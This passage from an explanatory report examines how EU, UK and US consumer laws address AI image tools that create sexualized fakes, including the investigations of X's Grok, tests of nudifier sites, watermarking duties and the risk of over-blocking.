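The vagueness can reasonably be defended, because a fixed failure rate would soon be out of date and a company could meet it by choosing easy test prompts. A flexible standard also becomes stricter as safeguards improve. But companies need worked examples to apply such a standard, and they didn't have final ones when the ban took effect. The European Commission announced draft guidelines that day in *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, with comments open until January 8, 2027. Until the Commission adopts a final version, the safest course for a team is to write down its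 own limits, explain them and keep its test results.

Developers of openly available models can't control what people do with a downloaded copy. The German nonprofit AlgorithmWatch has warned against making developers liable for every possible misuse, which it fears would paralyze research and favor large companies. According to Köver, the law addresses this by making anyone who deliberately removes an open model's safeguards responsible for the modified system. A company that fine-tunes an open model for its own photo editor should assume it takes on the same responsibility if the safeguards weaken.

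Regulators also have trouble checking whether safeguards work. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported that nine of the ten most-visited "nudifier" sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the day the ban began. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Their main safeguard seemed to be asking users to confirm that they had consent, but as with voice cloning, ticking a box doesn't prove consent. In a test of ten sites using a realistic AI-generated picture of a person, none rejected the picture because of its content, and six showed a nude result for free.

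Because the person in the test picture didn't exist, the results don't prove that the sites broke the ban. A site could recognize and refuse photos of real people, though this seems unlikely. Mantzarlis suggests giving regulators full access to how these sites process photos, or legally protecting tests that use donated photos of real people. Mainstream companies could use donated photos too, since a filter may treat real faces differently from invented ones.

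### Assessing risk before a change

The EU's Digital Services Act puts its strongest duties on very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess and reduce the serious risks their services create, and undergo audits. They must also assess a new function before deploying it if it is likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

On January 26, 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had done this for Grok (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It is examining whether X sent it a risk assessment of Grok's functions before adding them, and whether X properly assessed and reduced risks such as gender-based violence and harm to people's well-being. These risks cover much more than images of the intimate parts listed in the AI Act, so the investigation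 can include the bikini pictures. On December 3, Vergnolle was still describing the case as a test of the law.

The UK's Online Safety Act covers services where users can encounter each other's content, including small ones. Under section 9, a service must assess the risk of illegal content, and again before making any significant change to its design or operation. Adding a button that lets strangers edit each other's photos would seem to be such a change. The service must also use proportionate measures to stop people from encountering intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material.

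The British regulator Ofcom opened its own case on January 12. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on October 14, the case is still open, and Ofcom has made no finding on whether X broke the law. Ofcom has narrowed the case to illegal content. It had also found that accounts that hadn't proved their age could see some age-restricted pornography, though this wasn't directly related to Grok. X fixed the fault, and Ofcom set aside the duties on protecting children without reaching a conclusion on them. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

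Ofcom's powers depend heavily on whether users can share what they make. Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026) explains that the Act doesn't cover a chatbot that interacts with only one user at a time, doesn't search the web and can't make pornography. When a chatbot makes pictures without searching the web, the Act generally covers them only if users can share them with each other on the service or if they are pornographic, in which case the service must check users' ages. Ofcom therefore couldn't investigate the standalone Grok app for creating illegal images, although that app could make the same kinds of picture as Grok on X.

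A photo editor that only saves files to the user's computer would probably fall outside these duties. Adding a public gallery would probably make it a regulated service that needs a risk assessment before the gallery opens. The gallery adds risk by giving harmful pictures an audience, but someone can still use a private editor to make a fake nude and share it elsewhere.

Other British laws fill part of this gap. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data-protection law, is investigating X and xAI, including whether they had suitable safeguards against harmful pictures made from personal data. Since February 6, 2026, it has also been a crime in the UK to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one, but that law applies to users and doesn't require the feature team to add safeguards.

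### Safety claims under consumer law

On November 23, 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued Elon Musk's companies over Grok's sexualized images. The states argue that the companies' safety assurances misled consumers. No court has established these allegations, and the companies blame users who got around the safeguards.

Consumer-protection law can apply to almost any business that sells to the public, regardless of size, even without a special AI law. It requires companies to be truthful, so it mainly affects what they promise before launch. It doesn't normally prescribe a risk assessment or a particular filter.

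A feature team should collect every safety claim on its product page, help pages and app-store listing, and match each one to a test. "We found no sexual images in 3,000 tests on cropped portraits" is more informative to customers than "Our editor never creates sexual images of real people" and, unlike that claim, stays true if a filter later fails. The team also has to update its claims when it learns of a fault, since a claim that was accurate at launch can become misleading.

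The drawback is that a cautious company may avoid making any claims. Few companies publish error rates already, and a lawyer might advise against making more statements that a plaintiff could quote. Consumer law is also an awkward way to protect the person in the photo, who may never have seen the company's assurances or used the product.

### Marking AI-made files

Article 50(2) of the European AI Act separately requires companies that provide generative systems to mark the output in a form that software can detect, so that people are less likely to mistake a generated picture for a real one. The marks must be as effective and robust as technically feasible. The European Commission's *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* (2026) gives August 2, 2026 as the starting date. Systems already on the market by then had until December 2, according to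 Jarovsky. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, with the same kind of reduction for smaller companies.

The duty doesn't apply to tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user supplied. Adjusting the brightness of a portrait would be exempt. Replacing its background or drawing a new body below the neck probably wouldn't be. A team should decide for each function whether the duty applies.

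Marking AI-generated content may help viewers recognize a fake and investigators trace it, but it does little for the person shown, because a fake nude is still humiliating when it is marked.

### Whether these laws make early work pay

Supporters of the ban find the earlier rules inadequate and want to prevent harm that victims previously had to deal with afterwards. McNamara says that the EU is now stopping the abuse "at source" (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 46 women and four men to sexualized fakes. They complain that existing EU rules take effect only after the harm, rely on victims to find and report the pictures, and put the strongest duties on the largest platforms, although most of the harm is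 on small sites.

The figure of one in six women members should be read with some care. Only eight members, all women, had manipulated pictures of them online at the time. Another 22 appeared on pages that linked their names to AI tools for making such pictures, and some of the other cases were search records for which a picture may never have existed. The criticism of relying on victims to report harm is still sound, because user reports miss so much of it.

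The AI Act's ban changes a company's incentives because releasing an unsafe tool is itself the offence. For a company facing a €10 million fine, €100,000 of extra testing would pay for itself if it cut the chance of the fine by one percentage point. For the small company whose maximum fine is €700,000, the same testing would have to cut the chance by about 14 points. The fine alone is a weaker incentive for small companies, though losing access to the European market could cost them far more.

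Duties to assess risk are easier to satisfy on paper than in practice. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) says that Meta identified the risk of scam advertisements, but that the risk remained largely unchanged over four annual assessments. The finding is provisional and Meta can still contest it, but it suggests that Meta's assessments didn't lead to enough action.

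An assessment with tests that can stop a release, like those for the portrait button, is more likely to protect people if someone outside the team can see the results. The Digital Services Act partly allows this. It requires an assessment before deployment and lets the Commission examine it. Enforcement is slow, though. Ofcom and the Commission opened their cases on X in January, within weeks of the harm, but companies planning a launch in December still had no final decision from Ofcom to learn from.

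Over-blocking is the more serious objection to the ban. A regulator can fine a company heavily for failing to block a fake nude, but won't fine it for refusing a harmless request. To avoid the fine, a company may make its filter so strict that swimmers and breastfeeding mothers can't edit their own photos. The EU tried to limit this by requiring only "reasonable" measures and by excluding partial nudity, unrealistic art, medical uses and clothing try-ons that expose nothing intimate. These exclusions exempt such uses from the ban, but don't require companies to allow them.

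A team can add requests covered by these exclusions, such as try-ons and surgical drawings, to the sensitive subjects in its test set. The results would also help show a regulator that the team chose its threshold with some thought.

It is too early to know whether the ban reduces harm. The nudifier sites that stayed online were built for the banned purpose, and some of their operators may be hard to reach. A mainstream design company has more to lose and will probably respond sooner. The Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing to stop nudification apps spreading through their services, which could affect sites and apps that ignore regulators. Repeating Mantzarlis's test in a few months, and comparing EU visits with October's 6.3 million, would show whether the sites have become harder to use. Fewer visits wouldn't prove that people made fewer fakes, since some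 users would go elsewhere.

### Harms that these laws barely touch

None of these laws requires a design tool to check its drafts against existing apps. The maker of a copied app might have a claim under copyright or design law, but only after the copying, and possibly against the customer who published the design. The AI Act's ban also doesn't cover a poster tool that swaps one place name for another or a filter that makes a customer lose work.

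Poor representation gets slightly more attention. The amended AI Act lets companies use sensitive personal data, such as people's ethnicity, to find and correct certain biases, but only if other data, including synthetic data, won't work. Companies must protect the sensitive data, keep it from outsiders and delete it afterwards. This could help a team that needs real photos to test whether its photo editor treats people of different ethnicities equally. But the bias must be likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause illegal discrimination, and a narrow range of faces in generated pictures of doctors may not qualify. The European Union also states that the provision does not require companies to look for bias.

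Consumer law could apply to some of these cases if the company had made a specific promise. A freelancer who unknowingly sold a copied weather app might have a complaint against a company that advertised its tool as producing original designs. Without that promise, the freelancer would have a much weaker case.
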